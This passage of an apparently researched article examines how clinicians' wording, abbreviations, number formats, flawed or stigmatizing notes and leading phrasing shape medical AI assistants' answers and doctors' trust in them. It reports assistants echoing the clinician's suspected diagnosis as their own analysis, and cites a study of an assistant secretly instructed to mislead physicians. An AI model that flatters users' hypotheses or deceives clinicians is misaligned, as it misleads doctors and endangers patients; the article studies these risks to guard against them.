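If the model interprets "CA" as coronary artery disease, the patient appears to have a common cause of heart failure. The assistant might suggest an electrocardiogram and a blood test for a heart attack, and agree that the heart failure has probably flared up. If the product searches the literature first, it could retrieve documents based on the same interpretation. Each answer would look sensible, and the clinician, who knows the intended meaning, might not notice the misinterpretation.

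The right reading depends partly on who is writing. With $c$ for the words around the abbreviation, the odds of the two meanings are

$$\frac{P(\text{coronary} \mid c)}{P(\text{cancer} \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{coronary})}{P(c \mid \text{cancer})} \times \frac{P(\text{coronary})}{P(\text{cancer})}.$$

Suppose a query's mention of heart failure and Lasix is five times as likely if "CA" means coronary artery than if it means cancer, but "CA" means cancer 20 times as often in general medical text. The odds of coronary artery to cancer are then 5 × 1/20, or one to four, so cancer is the better guess. In a cardiology department where "CA" means coronary artery nine times as often as cancer, the same query gives odds of 45 to one in favor of coronary artery. A model that guesses cancer there may have reasoned well without knowing how the department uses the abbreviation. The clinician could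 remove the ambiguity by typing the term in full.

Even with official lists, an abbreviation can mean different things at different hospitals. Harshe and colleagues found that "AA" stood for "Alcoholics Anonymous" on one Florida hospital's approved list and "Acute Appendectomy" on an Idaho hospital's list. They also describe a patient whose record wrongly implied cerebral palsy for four years because somebody had misread "CP", short for cleft palate. AI tools make similar mistakes. One that drafts notes from recorded consultations turned "BBL", a light treatment for facial skin, into "Brazilian Butt Lift".

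A clinician can guard against misreadings by writing out any term with a second plausible meaning, especially in a patient's history, where the rest of the query may not make the meaning clear. The assistant could also state its interpretation at the start of the answer ("taking CA to mean cancer") so that the clinician can correct it.

### Small models that run inside the hospital

Privacy rules lead some hospitals to prefer models that run on their own computers. These are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so they are more likely to have trouble with rare terms. *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) tested several with 2 to 7 billion parameters. General-purpose models were good at spotting acronyms (the best found 98.8%), but the highest score for expanding them was only about 0.66. The score rose to about 0.81 when a general model found the acronyms and a medical model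 expanded them.

These scores measure word overlap, not the share of acronyms that a model got right. A model that wrote "pulmonary edema" for "pulmonary embolism" would get half credit for the word "pulmonary", although the error could be fatal. The two scores also come from different sets of text, with 2,026 passages for the first and 6,299 for the second. In the second test, the researchers supplied the correct acronym and assumed that the first stage never failed. The medical models outperformed the general ones on the larger set, so medical training probably helps, but the gain from 0.66 to 0.81 is not a reliable measure of how much.

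The acronym had a meaning other than its most common one in the collection in only 9.7% of the 6,299 passages, so a simple lookup table of the most common meanings would have been right about 90% of the time. Building that exact table would have required seeing the answers, but a hospital could compile one for its own notes, and a small model might do better with such a list in its instructions.

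Some models expanded abbreviations incorrectly while stating 98% confidence, so their stated confidence would not have revealed the errors. The passages came from research abstracts, which are usually written in full sentences. Hospital notes contain less context and more local terms, so the models might do worse on them.

MedLingo and PLACID scored only how models expanded terms, and neither tested whether a misread term led to a wrong diagnosis. A model could misread "AVSS" and still diagnose the patient correctly if the query also gave the temperature and pulse. But misreading a single term in the history, such as "CA", could change the whole list of possible diagnoses. There is therefore little direct evidence on how local jargon affects diagnosis. To find out, a hospital would have to run a paired-prompt test with its own terms, using the abbreviation in one prompt and the full words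 in the other.

### The same numbers in different formats

Abbreviations also affect how accurately models handle measurements. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, gave 17 models the vital signs of real patients in three formats: labelled data fields, full sentences with units, and text in the style of real clinical notes. The values and the questions stayed the same. These were GPT-5's results:

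| Task | Data fields | Full sentences | Note style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one value | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Do a calculation, such as average blood pressure | 97.3% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Find when a value was highest, lowest or first crossed a threshold | 86.7% | 84.8% | 72.2% |
| Count the readings that meet a condition | 78.6% | 79.6% | 62.2% |

Full sentences did about as well as data fields, so prose itself was not the problem. To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature of the full sentences at a time in the counting task. Abbreviations and missing units caused most of the errors, while changes in punctuation or the order of the measurements made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that a label such as "heart rate" and a unit such as "bpm" help the model identify what a number refers to, and that accuracy falls when both cues are weak.

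Some of the loss may have other causes. The note-style texts were nearly three times as long as the full sentences, and the researchers found mistakes in four of the 100 they checked by hand. These problems could explain a few points of the loss but are unlikely to explain the 16-point drop in the counting task.

The query in the running example gives one heart rate and one oxygen level, and models find single values reliably in any format. The risk is greater in a product that searches the patient's chart. If the clinician asks when the man's oxygen level first fell below 92% after his knee operation, the assistant may have to go through dozens of readings. Such "first time below" questions were the hardest kind of comparison for nearly all the models. Nguyen and colleagues advise clinicians to include units, especially when they abbreviate the name of the measurement.

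A hospital choosing a small model should test how it handles words and numbers separately. Medical training helped with acronyms in PLACID, but several medical models in this experiment were worse with numbers than the general models they came from. For example, when working from data fields, MediPhi got 22% of the calculations right, compared with 76% for its parent model.

### False statements in hospital notes

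A model can understand every word of a note and still accept a false statement in it too readily. Omar, Sorin and colleagues investigated this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the three kinds of material they used: real discharge notes, each with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The researchers asked the models whether each text contained false medical information, then repeated the question with various faulty arguments, such as an appeal to a senior doctor's authority.

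The type of text had a much larger effect on whether the models accepted a false claim than a senior clinician's endorsement did. According to Science-Based Medicine, models asked the plain question accepted the false claim in 46% of the discharge notes and 9% of the Reddit posts. Across all the material, they accepted it 32% of the time with the plain question and 35% when told that a senior clinician endorsed it.

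The notes and posts contained different false claims, although Science-Based Medicine describes them as the same, so comparing them doesn't show that models believe whatever sounds like a doctor. Physicians invented the claims in the notes, while the posts repeated rumours already in circulation. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a report by HealthManagement, gives examples of both. The notes included advice to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients, and the posts made claims about rectal garlic. A model may well have read rebuttals of a popular myth during training, but not of a mild falsehood that somebody had just made up. The false line in a discharge note is also harder to spot because it sits among many true ones.

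The physicians' short cases were also in professional language, yet HealthManagement reports that models rarely accepted the false claims in them, so clinical wording alone can't explain the 46%. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to put the same false claim into a discharge note and a Reddit post with the same length and surrounding facts.

Models also varied widely around this average. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and newer systems may do better.

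Honest mistakes are common in real notes. Frings and colleagues cite a British study in which more than half of the discharge summaries contained inaccurate diagnoses. Deliberately planting false advice may still seem artificial, and the scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes an earlier experiment by Omar's group as unlike real clinical use because it involved intentional misrepresentation.

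In the running example, the summary from the knee operation might include the line "Some breathlessness is expected for several weeks after surgery." If the product retrieved that line from the chart, the assistant could repeat it as a reason not to worry. Asking the assistant to check the note for errors would be a weak safeguard, because the models in this experiment had received that instruction. Clinicians should check any reassurance from an old note against the patient's current condition.

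### Words that judge the patient

Notes can also influence an answer by expressing an attitude towards the patient. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. Experts wrote a neutral version of each case, then replaced up to 21 words or passages with stigmatizing ones. Some replacements expressed doubt about the patient's account, such as changing "still has 10/10 pain" to "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Others blamed patients for not following treatment or described them in demeaning terms.

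The models chose between four treatment plans for each case. The least intensive plan scored 0, the two middle plans each scored 50, and the most intensive scored 100. For the patient with sickle cell disease, the plans ranged from an injection of ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a 4 mg dose of the strong opioid hydromorphone.

All nine models tended towards less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence had a statistically significant effect, which grew as the researchers added more. Expressions of doubt lowered the treatment scores most. Fibromyalgia was the condition most affected, perhaps because no blood test or scan can confirm it, so the model must rely mostly on the patient's account. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which physicians also treated patients less aggressively after reading stigmatizing notes.

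The scores measure how much treatment a model recommended, not whether the recommendation was right. More treatment is not always better, because large opioid doses carry risks. But if the facts are the same, a doctor's tone does not justify giving a patient less pain relief.

Some of the pairs published by Huang and colleagues differ in substance, although they state that only the framing differed. "Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" became "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral version, which changes the frequency and omits that he runs out. "Poor effort" in a movement test is also a different observation from movement "limited by discomfort". These differences in information may therefore explain part of the effect. The change from "still has" to "is insisting" is a fairer test of framing, and it belongs to the category that affected treatment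 most.

The experiment also had only four underlying cases. The researchers made 128 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race, but these are closer to repeats than to new patients. The agreement among nine models makes the direction of the result fairly convincing, but its size in other conditions is uncertain.

The stigmatizing language had a much larger effect than those personal details. By contrast, *The Medium is the Message*, a 2025 MIT study, found that changing patients' attributes led to inconsistent treatment recommendations, according to Nguyen and colleagues' summary. The models in the newer experiment may be less sensitive to such details, or the different results may be due to the cases used. Either way, a hospital that checks its assistant only for differences by race or gender could miss bias caused by the wording of the notes.

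The researchers ran the main tests with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, then turned it up for the most affected model in each condition. More reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, and it helped more than having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language.

In the running example, the man might tell the doctor that this breathlessness feels different from his earlier flare-ups, which is a valuable clue because it points away from the diagnosis the clinician already has in mind. Writing "Pt insists this isn't his usual CHF" may lead the assistant to discount this clue, while "patient reports that this feels different from previous episodes" records it neutrally. "Noncompliant with Lasix" is also less useful than "missed his Lasix for four days because he couldn't get to the pharmacy". The longer version keeps the missed doses, which are evidence for heart failure,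 and adds how long he went without the drug and why.

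## How clinicians judge the answer they get back

Suppose that in the running example the assistant replies that the findings fit a flare-up of heart failure and that doubling the Lasix is reasonable. The reply has no obvious errors and reads like a well-informed colleague's opinion. The clinician now has to decide how much to trust the assistant's agreement.

### Trusting the machine and trusting oneself

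Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. Research on it began in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, divide the mistakes it causes into omission errors, where people overlook a problem that the machine failed to flag, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation. For example, a clinician makes an omission error by never considering a clot because the assistant didn't mention one, and a commission error by doubling a dose because the assistant wrongly approved it.

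Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and accept evidence that fits what one already believes, and to disregard the rest. When the assistant contradicts the clinician, confirmation bias would lead the clinician to dismiss the answer, whereas automation bias would lead them to accept it. When the assistant agrees, both biases favour accepting the answer, so an observer can't tell which one influenced the clinician.

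Leading phrasing makes the assistant more likely to agree with the clinician. Lopez and colleagues found that the assistant may present the clinician's hypothesis as its own analysis. The clinician then counts the answer as a second opinion, although it may only restate that hypothesis in better prose.

This matters more because doctors seem to take AI advice seriously. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a randomized study of internal medicine faculty. The faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human. That may be reasonable when the advice is equally good, but a specialist who has examined the patient has new evidence that an assistant lacks if it has read only the clinician's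 query.

### When the assistant confirms a mistake

Rosbach and colleagues use Rosenbacke's term "false confirmation" for cases where wrong AI advice reinforces a person's wrong judgement. In Rosenbacke's study, medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with AI help. Almost none of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

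A doctor who hears no objection has little reason to change course, so a better test of bias is whether people treat the same advice differently when it matches their own view. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a mock AI recommendation. They rated the recommendation more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. In another experiment it describes, advice that agreed with people's first judgement made them more certain.

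Clinicians are justified in becoming somewhat more certain when independent advice agrees with them, and a recommendation that matches a competent professional's view is more likely to be right. Neither result therefore proves that clinicians made a mistake. They are mistaken if they become just as certain when the wording of their own query led to the advice.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's own mistaken first estimate, the expert's final answer tended to stay closer to the AI's, and confidence generally rose. Part of this pattern could arise without bias, because an expert who simply repeated the first estimate would also land near the AI's, but the rise in confidence is harder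 to explain that way.

The researchers also put half of the evaluations under time pressure, expecting it to strengthen confirmation bias. Instead, the experts relied more on the AI overall, and their acceptance of its answer was less closely tied to whether it agreed with their own judgment. A hurried clinician may therefore be more prone to automation bias than to confirmation bias. The AI in this study produced a number from an image, so the result may not apply to written answers that include an argument for a diagnosis.

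### When the assistant is wrong and the doctor might have been right

Most trials of automation bias give doctors wrong advice and measure how much their accuracy falls. An early example, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 457 hospitalist physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 of the clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

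Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points from the unaided baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they saw systematically biased predictions. The explanations highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used. The physician Bihorac (2026) notes in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* that these explanations recovered little of the lost accuracy. Highlighting doesn't show why the model drew its conclusion from those areas, so this result is weak evidence about explanations in words.

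*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published by Qazi and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2026, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had reason to be wary of AI because they had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

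| | Accurate advice available | Flawed advice available | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the whole loss came from the other three, the reasoning score in those cases dropped by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read a flawed answer was probably larger.

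The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice left these doctors worse off than no advice would have. Bihorac points out that it also doesn't show the course was useless, because everyone took it.

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong answers in some settings. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. However, in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026)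 found that experience gave 225 physicians no clear protection against an assistant secretly instructed to mislead them.

More reassuringly, in an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Physicians may resist wrong advice when they already have a firm view, which would fit the evidence on confirmation bias. If so, a firm view would not protect them when the wrong advice agrees with it.

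*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. The researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes written by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes written by doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They take this as strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. The result counts against wholesale copying, but comparing whole groups of notes could easily miss a few cases where a doctor accepted a bad suggestion.

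A smaller effect appeared in *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, where physicians used written reports to classify deposits in the neck arteries. With help from the model DeepSeek-R1, junior physicians cut their most common error from 88 readings to 21. But 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) were right without AI and wrong with it. Doctors sometimes change their minds when they read the same report twice, so the model may not have caused all 33. The reversals typically occurred when the report's wording was ambiguous or the boundaries between categories were indistinct.

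### Citations that seem to support the answer

Clinicians often use citations to judge an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a retrieval system. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own. Each rating appeared below an instruction to judge the sources separately from whether the answer seemed correct.

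Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Apparent support from a citation made a large difference when physician and system disagreed:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

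It was reasonable for physicians to give more weight to an answer that a citation seemed to support, even though the fall from 92.0% to 34.8% looks alarming. In the 144 disagreements where one side was right and a citation seemed to support CORA, CORA was right 121 times, or 84%. Without apparent support, it was right in 50 of 75, or 67%. However, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong despite apparent support.

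The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read its sources more generously, despite the instructions, so the answer itself could explain some of the apparent effect of citations.

The published counts also include 44 decisions in which the physician and CORA were both wrong, and the physician did not end up with the right answer in any of them. The system offered a correction only when it was right and the physician was wrong. A clinician loses that chance to be corrected when leading phrasing steers an assistant into repeating the clinician's mistake.

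### Lists and step-by-step explanations

The form of the answer may also affect how closely a doctor checks it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All of them diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and scans. One group had no AI help. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

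| | Gain over no AI | GPT-4's first choice correct | Radiologists followed a wrong first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the model's mistakes. The figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but radiologists shown a single diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those shown the reasoning. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a single diagnosis seems to come from GPT-4 being right slightly more often and radiologists following its correct answers more readily.

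GPT-4 also made different mistakes on different cases depending on the format. Its first choice was wrong in four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a single diagnosis and seven with a list, so the last column depends heavily on how convincing a few wrong answers were. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning. However, a statistical adjustment across all the cases still favoured the reasoning.

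The radiologists given lists nevertheless often chose the top item when it was wrong, and in three of the 20 cases the right diagnosis was lower on GPT-4's list. Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that a list of five conditions can look complete, which makes a reader less likely to think of a sixth. In the running example, a list of heart failure, pneumonia, arrhythmia, anaemia and lung disease could discourage the clinician from thinking of a clot.

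### How much is agreement worth?

In an example with invented numbers, a clinician and an assistant are each right in 80% of cases, independently of each other. When both are wrong, they name the same wrong diagnosis. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree in 68% of cases. When they agree, they are right 64/68 ≈ 94% of the time.

Now suppose that the clinician names the suspected diagnosis and the assistant leans towards it. The assistant is right in 95% of the cases where the clinician is right, and repeats the clinician's error in half of the others. Out of 100 cases:

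| | Independent assistant | Steered assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right, assistant agrees | 64 | 76 |
| Clinician right, assistant disagrees | 16 | 4 |
| Clinician wrong, assistant agrees | 4 | 10 |
| Clinician wrong, assistant disagrees | 16 | 10 |
| Total agreement | 68 | 86 |
| Share of agreement that is right | 94% | 88% |

Agreement is now more common but less reliable, with its reliability falling from 94% to 88%. The steered assistant endorses 10 of the clinician's 20 wrong diagnoses, whereas the independent one would have endorsed only 4.

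The steered assistant could also score higher on an ordinary accuracy test. If it finds the right diagnosis whenever it challenges a mistake, it is right in 86 cases out of 100, compared with 80 for the independent assistant. It raises fewer false alarms too. A hospital that compared only accuracy would choose the assistant that catches fewer of its doctors' errors.

The general rule depends on two probabilities. Let $a$ be the chance that the assistant names the clinician's diagnosis when that diagnosis is right, and $b$ the chance that it does so when the diagnosis is wrong. Then

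$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

The clinician's odds of being right start at 4 to 1. Agreement from the independent assistant multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and agreement from the steered one multiplies them by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. An assistant that always repeated the clinician would have $a = b = 1$, so its agreement would not change the odds.

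The gap is wider in hard cases, where clinicians have the most reason to want a second opinion. If the clinician is right only half the time and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, an answer that the clinician and assistant agree on is right 80% of the time with the independent assistant and 66% of the time with the steered one.

A real assistant's errors are not fully independent of the clinician's, even when it never sees the clinician's view, because the same cases tend to be hard for both. The counts published by Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA, which answered from the questions alone, was wrong in 9% of the decisions where the physician had been right and 20% of those where the physician had been wrong. Leading phrasing would add to this dependence. However, when both are wrong they may name different diagnoses, which would make agreement more reliable than in the example.

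Patients can make the same mistake. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people often treated a match between an AI's assessment and their doctor's as independent confirmation. If the man in the running example typed his doctor's diagnosis of a heart failure flare-up into a chatbot, he might get the same false reassurance.

### Few trials follow the wording through to the decision

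In the trials by Jabbour, Qazi, Spitzer and Chanda and their colleagues, the researchers prepared the AI's output in advance, so everyone in a group saw the same advice. This made a fair comparison possible, but it also meant that the doctors' own wording could not affect what the AI told them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* likewise observes that most randomized evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than support during a consultation.

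Fixed advice also produces a different kind of error from the kind a doctor's own query produces. A planted mistake often contradicts what the doctor would have concluded, which gives the doctor a chance to notice it. Bihorac describes a case from Qazi's trial in which the patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis instead. A doctor who had recognized the pattern would have seen the conflict. An error that came from the doctor's own query creates no such conflict, so the trials could underestimate how often doctors miss errors of that kind.

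It would therefore be wrong to estimate total harm by multiplying the rate at which wording causes models to give wrong answers by the rate at which wrong advice misleads doctors, because the second rate was measured mostly in doctors who had no stake in the wrong answer.

In a trial closer to practice, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians open access to a chatbot and let them write their own queries. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well when it worked alone. Physicians might have steered the model toward the diagnosis they suspected, which could explain part of that gap, but they might also have written vague queries or ignored good answers. The trial randomized access to the chatbot, not the wording of queries. To measure the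 full effect of wording, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to name or withhold their suspected diagnosis, let a live assistant answer, and record the doctors' final decisions.

Experience alone may not teach doctors how much to trust an AI. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The medicine worked equally well in both groups, but the physicians struggled to learn this, even though they saw enough patient outcomes to work it out. Real emergency doctors have even less to learn from, because a patient with a missed clot may return to a different hospital.

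### What to check before relying on agreement

Bihorac writes that "Agreement can be reassuring but also deceiving", and would want to know how the second opinion was formed. The clinician can start by rereading the query. If it named heart failure, or the assistant read a chart that did, an answer of "heart failure" adds little. The clinician can then start a new conversation, give the assistant only the findings, and see whether it reaches the same diagnosis.

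The clinician can also check whether the answer adds anything new. A finding the clinician had overlooked, or a reason why the recent surgery matters less than it seems, could justify more confidence. A fluent restatement of the ankle swelling and history of heart failure gives no reason for more confidence, because the clinician had already considered both.

When the AI's answer includes a new finding, clinicians need to check that it comes from the patient's own records. In the myasthenia case, the AI supported its wrong diagnosis with an electromyogram, a test of the electrical activity of muscles, which the physicians had never received. They could have caught this without specialist knowledge by comparing the answer with the chart.

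It also helps to check what the answer leaves out. If it never mentions the knee replacement, it omits the strongest evidence against the clinician's view.

When the answer cites a source, the clinician should check whether the source supports the diagnosis or only the dose. Finding a relevant passage is not enough, since the physicians in the CORA experiment abandoned correct answers even though they could see the sources.

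Even when the assistant and the clinician agree on the most likely diagnosis, that doesn't settle what to do. The clinician can ask the assistant what would be most dangerous to miss, and should judge the reply by the patient's findings, not by whether it matches the clinician's own view.

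## Whether the interface should rewrite the question

A clinician who knows about steering can leave a suspected diagnosis out of the first message, but a tired one will often type it anyway. The software could deal with this by changing what the model receives, most directly by rewriting the query in neutral form (query normalization).

Rewriting a question can mean cleaning up its language or removing the clinician's opinion. Cleaning up the language changes "SOB" to "shortness of breath" and corrects typing errors, but keeps everything the clinician meant. Removing the opinion deletes phrases like "likely CHF exacerbation again", which are part of what the clinician meant. A product can do one without the other, and the risks differ.

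### Six ways to handle the query

| Design | What it removes from the model's first input | What it can lose | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the query as written | Nothing | Nothing | The answer endorses a mistake and nothing looks wrong |
| Rewrite it silently | Opinion, slant, shorthand | History, hedges, the actual request | Usually not at all, because the clinician never sees the rewrite |
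| Show the rewrite for approval | Opinion, slant, shorthand | Time, and any detail the clinician fails to restore | A fact on the screen is missing or altered |
| Ask a clarifying question | Ambiguity, but not the opinion | Time | The question is irrelevant, or the clinician replies by repeating the suspicion |
| Answer with and without the hypothesis | The opinion, from one of two inputs | Time and computing cost | The answers differ for no clinical reason, or both omit the same condition |
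| Keep the hypothesis in a separate field until after a first answer | The opinion | At first, any impression the clinician can't put into words | The clinician types the diagnosis into the field for findings |

For the running example, a silent rewrite might read:

> A 71-year-old man with congestive heart failure has been short of breath since this morning. Heart rate 112, oxygen saturation 90% on room air, mild ankle swelling. Knee replacement three weeks ago. What is the most likely diagnosis?

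The rewrite removes the clinician's diagnosis, but it also removes the word "again" and the fact that the man already takes furosemide, which only the request to double the dose conveyed. A clinician who asked about a dose and received a diagnosis would notice that the question had changed, but might not notice that the drug had been left out. The new question is also a poor one, because heart failure may well be the most likely diagnosis, and a model could say so without mentioning the clot.

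If the interface showed this text first, the clinician could put the furosemide back in. But people may approve a tidy paragraph without reading it closely, which is automation bias applied to the question instead of the answer.

A good clarifying question would be "Have you ruled out other causes, such as a clot after the knee operation?" It takes seconds to answer, and the clinician reads the missing diagnosis before seeing any dose. However, the model has to generate the possibility of a clot from a query that points to heart failure. A vaguer question, such as "Is there anything else I should know?", might only get the reply "no, just his usual CHF".

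If the interface shows two answers side by side, one made with the clinician's suspected diagnosis and one without it, the clinician might see that pulmonary embolism appears only in the second. An interface could instead use separate fields, where the clinician types the findings in one box and "CHF exacerbation, plan to double Lasix" in another. The software sends the text in the second box only after it has shown the answer to the first.

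### What neutral wording did to patients' questions

The most detailed test of neutral rewriting used questions from patients, not clinicians. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) began with a pilot on 949 exam cases from MedQA and 921 from the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4.1-mini had to name the diagnosis without answer options. In one variation, the user contradicted the model's usual answer ("I think the answer should not be..."). In another, the user proposed a different answer and asked whether the model agreed.

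| | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the plain question | 59.9% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy when the user contradicted the usual answer | 49.2% | 16.4% |
| Accuracy when the user proposed another answer and asked for agreement | 76.4% | 46.5% |

The contradiction lowered accuracy. On MedQA, the published figures imply that it changed about 21% of answers from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right. Asking for agreement raised accuracy, changing about 19% of answers from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong.

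This doesn't show that leading questions are safe. The proposed answer always differed from the model's own, so it may often have been right when the model had been wrong, and could be easy to reject when the model had been right. In the published example, the user suggests cirrhosis for a textbook case of leukaemia, but a clinician's mistaken suspicion is usually much more plausible.

The main experiment used 2,697 questions that patients sent to the online service HealthCareMagic. Language models rewrote each question in three steps. An extractor listed the patient's demographic details, symptoms and test results. A rewriter turned the message into a short third-person case without emotional language or irrelevant details, ending with "What is the most likely diagnosis?" A checker then compared the rewrite with the extracted list and reported any added or missing facts.

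Five models answered both versions. To score the answers, Li and colleagues had three stronger models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) propose up to ten plausible diagnoses for each case, and mark which were highly likely and which were too dangerous to miss. A diagnosis counted if at least two of the three agreed. If $D$ is the list in an answer, $P$ the plausible set and $S$ the dangerous set, then

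$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{|D \cap P|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{coverage of dangerous conditions} = \frac{|D \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

Coverage of highly likely conditions works the same way. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the patient's own words and the figure after it is for the neutral version:

| | Diagnoses per answer | Plausibility | Highly likely conditions covered | Dangerous conditions covered |
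|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.5 → 3.8 | 84.4% → 86.6% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 32.6% → 26.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.5 → 3.4 | 78.1% → 87.9% | 74.3% → 50.8% | 44.3% → 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.6 → 3.6 | 82.6% → 84.2% | 67.9% → 54.5% | 34.0% → 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4.6 → 3.5 | 84.1% → 86.5% | 65.5% → 50.1% | 33.3% → 26.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7 → 3.6 | 80.9% → 82.9% | 65.2% → 47.0% | 27.4% → 24.9% |
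| Physicians' original replies | 2.2 | 83.4% | 41.3% | 16.7% |

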